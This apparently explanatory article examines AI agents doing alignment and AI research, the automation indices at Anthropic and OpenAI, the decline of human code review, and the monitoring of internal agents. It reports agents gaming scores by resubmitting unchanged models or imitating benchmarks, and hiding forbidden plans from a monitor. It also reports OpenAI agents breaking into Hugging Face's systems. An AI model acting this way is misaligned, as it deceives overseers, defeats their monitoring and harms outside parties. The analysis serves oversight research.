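Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the faults. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

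Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted an idea without seeing its score and could not improve it, while the agents saw every score and tried again. The agents' result is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 2 points (a figure invented for illustration), the best score would be about 5 points too high.

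Some of the human results were also very weak. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. For deception, Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six researchers closed 20%, but the 85% comes from the agents' best methods, while the 20% is the average of the human ideas. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed well over half of the gap.

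A fairer test would let people see their scores and revise their methods over the same 48 hours. It would be expensive, since Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the price difference supports the division of labour that Chen and colleagues propose, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents try many methods, and people refine the best ones.

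Human ideas didn't help as starting points either. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. But the agents in both groups had read the same published research and relied on it heavily, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a published technique. When the team removed the literature review from one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although a single run is weak evidence.

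### Cheating, and errors that nobody notices

After the runs, a monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Ten agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewing monitor. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the 39 was among the methods the team reported.

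The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor detected. The monitor ran on the same model as the researchers, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. It says this may not hold for future models.

Cheating is not the only danger. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment research could fail even if no agent sabotages it:

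1. Alignment research includes important tasks with no clear standard of success.
2. People find many of these tasks hard to supervise.
3. The agents' work on them can therefore look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.
4. The developers then wrongly believe that the next model is safe.

The success on ten measurable faults doesn't refute this argument. Chen and colleagues chose those faults partly because they could use benchmarks, rather than human judgement, to tell whether a method worked. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. They also expect some harder faults to appear only when a model works for days. Agents couldn't test hundreds of remedies for those faults in half an hour each, so alignment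 might improve more slowly than capability.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, the new data had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The method needed only about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet 5 was working to improve scores in Petri audits, and the final comparison also used Petri. In the main experiment, nobody had used Petri to develop or select the methods. The result is therefore weaker evidence that training on so few examples would make a model equally safe in use.

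### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

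Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so people still closely directed most of it. None of the measured areas had reached AL5, the level at which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system would find a problem, work out a solution, and develop, test and deploy it without people.

"Leading" in this sense therefore means much less than leading a research project. A person still sets the goal and can intervene, much as with a human on the loop. People would not normally say that an employee who is given a goal and works out the details leads the laboratory's research.

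Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Small rating errors could change the share of work that Claude is said to lead. If 70% of the work were really at AL3 and the models rated a tenth of that work one level too high, this alone would add seven percentage points to the share.

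Such errors probably don't explain the whole rise, because the same method should have inflated the February figure too. But the index counts work above a threshold, and a modest improvement can move many tasks across it at once, so the jump from 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. The records are also internal to the company, so outsiders can't rate the same tasks and compare results.

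### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

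The company bases the claim on its own measurements. It used an AI classifier to judge whether its researchers' agents had succeeded at their tasks, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

This is consistent with the claim, since OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction. It shows how much human involvement that phrase can cover, though the tasks were shorter than the multi-day ones in the definition. The figure includes only tasks the classifier identified as successful. Nobody ran the same tasks without help, so how many would have failed without it is unknown.

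Agents had also become part of daily work. By mid-August, the median researcher (ranked by agent use) used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. The research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment still adds a workday to the agents' total. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

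The researchers used agents for more kinds of work than in January, especially technical help and monitoring experiments. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems after attendance fell. The agents had therefore taken over much of the work of carrying out research, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output.

### Has the research become faster?

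The code agents write, the experiments they run and the hours they work are inputs to research, not checked results. OpenAI makes this distinction too, and warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity. For example, its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but they also had much more computing power than a year earlier.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Yet in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. The two findings are compatible because, by the speed-up formula, even instant coding could double the pace only if coding had taken at least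 half of the original time.

A gain of less than a doubling can still be substantial, and estimates of such gains can be unreliable. METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the dangers of automated research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used its model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty people have in answering such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that research could speed up a good deal before anyone fully automated it.

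In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to AI research could reinforce itself, with better models speeding up the research that produces better models. Two of the economists summarise the paper in a July note for METR (2026). The effect depends on the strength of this feedback, and they are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

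A simplified example shows why the strength matters. Suppose each gain in capability leads to a further gain r times as large. If r is 0.5, the gains eventually add up to twice the first one. If r is 0.9, they add up to ten times the first one, and if r is 1 or more, they have no limit. A fairly small error in estimating r can therefore change the forecast from a limited total gain to an unlimited one.

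Shortages of data, computing power or experiments could end an acceleration. But the two economists do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their estimates of the model's numbers "very loose". They identify what to measure but do not show that such an acceleration has begun. They say the laboratories have released useful data in recent months and could release much more.

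### More code at one company

The most detailed evidence on output comes from outside the AI laboratories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version.

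The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change over the same period among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate of the effect of AI is a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted the tools, and the rest of the gain came as the developer used them more.

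The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result rules out zero. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also found no sign that developers reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

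Although monthly output rose, changes that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 22% longer from first version to final decision than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The AI-authored changes may have been harder in ways that the comparison could not capture. But a company can finish more work even if each change takes longer, provided that more changes are in progress at once and some are waiting for a reviewer.

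### Less human review

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with automated review. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with at least one human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

These percentages understate the change in absolute numbers. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly a ninefold increase. The number that people commented on also rose, from 39 to about 65, but more slowly than the total.

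He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but not as evidence that quality held steady. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to fix a bug soon after an AI-authored change than to add a feature. But these measures can miss defects that cause no immediate trouble, and code that later becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues also consider the company an unusually favourable case, since it placed no limit on spending for AI tools.

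*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar trend in open-source code for AI research, based on 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests each quarter. By the end of the period, 17% showed traceable use of AI. People reviewed these less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the share of changes that another person reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

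Human review has also become the limiting step at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A laboratory can respond by hiring reviewers, accepting the delay, or letting AI review more of the code. AI review reduces the share of the time taken up by human work, but it improves reliability only if the AI reviewer catches faults that the AI author missed.

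### Monitoring 30,000 agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Nobody could follow them individually, so Anthropic relies mainly on other AI systems to monitor them. One system checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and can block it. A second examines records of the agents' work afterwards to find problems that develop slowly or involve several agents.

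The first monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. The second flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the most serious cases. Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged. The agents must therefore produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people examine about one in every one to two million of them through this process. People also see some of the agents' work when they supervise or review particular tasks.

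The low number of blocked decisions may mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful, or that the monitor misses much of it. To show which, Anthropic would need to publish an audit of the monitor that uses deliberately inserted harmful actions, the same kind of audit that human reviewers need. The 50 cases a week depend on the earlier automated steps, since a person can only judge transcripts that a monitor has passed on.

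Anthropic also estimated that in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all its AI research and development, and 12% of the computing power for the part that AI carried out. Anthropic calls computing power an imperfect measure because some safety research needs a lot of human time and little computing.

### Pauses in July, August and September

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a training service, which it later restored with more restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, other research continued, and the company improved the security of its research systems and extended its monitoring.

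On 7 August, early evidence that the unreleased Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities led to further restrictions. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% on models of Astra's class but rose by 17.2% on other models. The increase offset about 85% of the reduction. These figures imply that total use fell by about 2%.

OpenAI concludes that when new controls prevent researchers from using computing power as planned, they will find other uses for it. A pause can therefore reduce the danger from one model while the company's other research continues at almost the same scale. That may be what the company wants if only one model is dangerous. But a government that wanted to slow AI progress overall would have to restrict the total use of computing power, or specify what laboratories may do with the computing power that a pause frees.

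OpenAI paused training again in September, after another incident. Both times the company could stop the work, which is part of oversight, but it decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown. Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access similar to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The evaluators could check the automation ratings against the original records and test how much the monitors miss.
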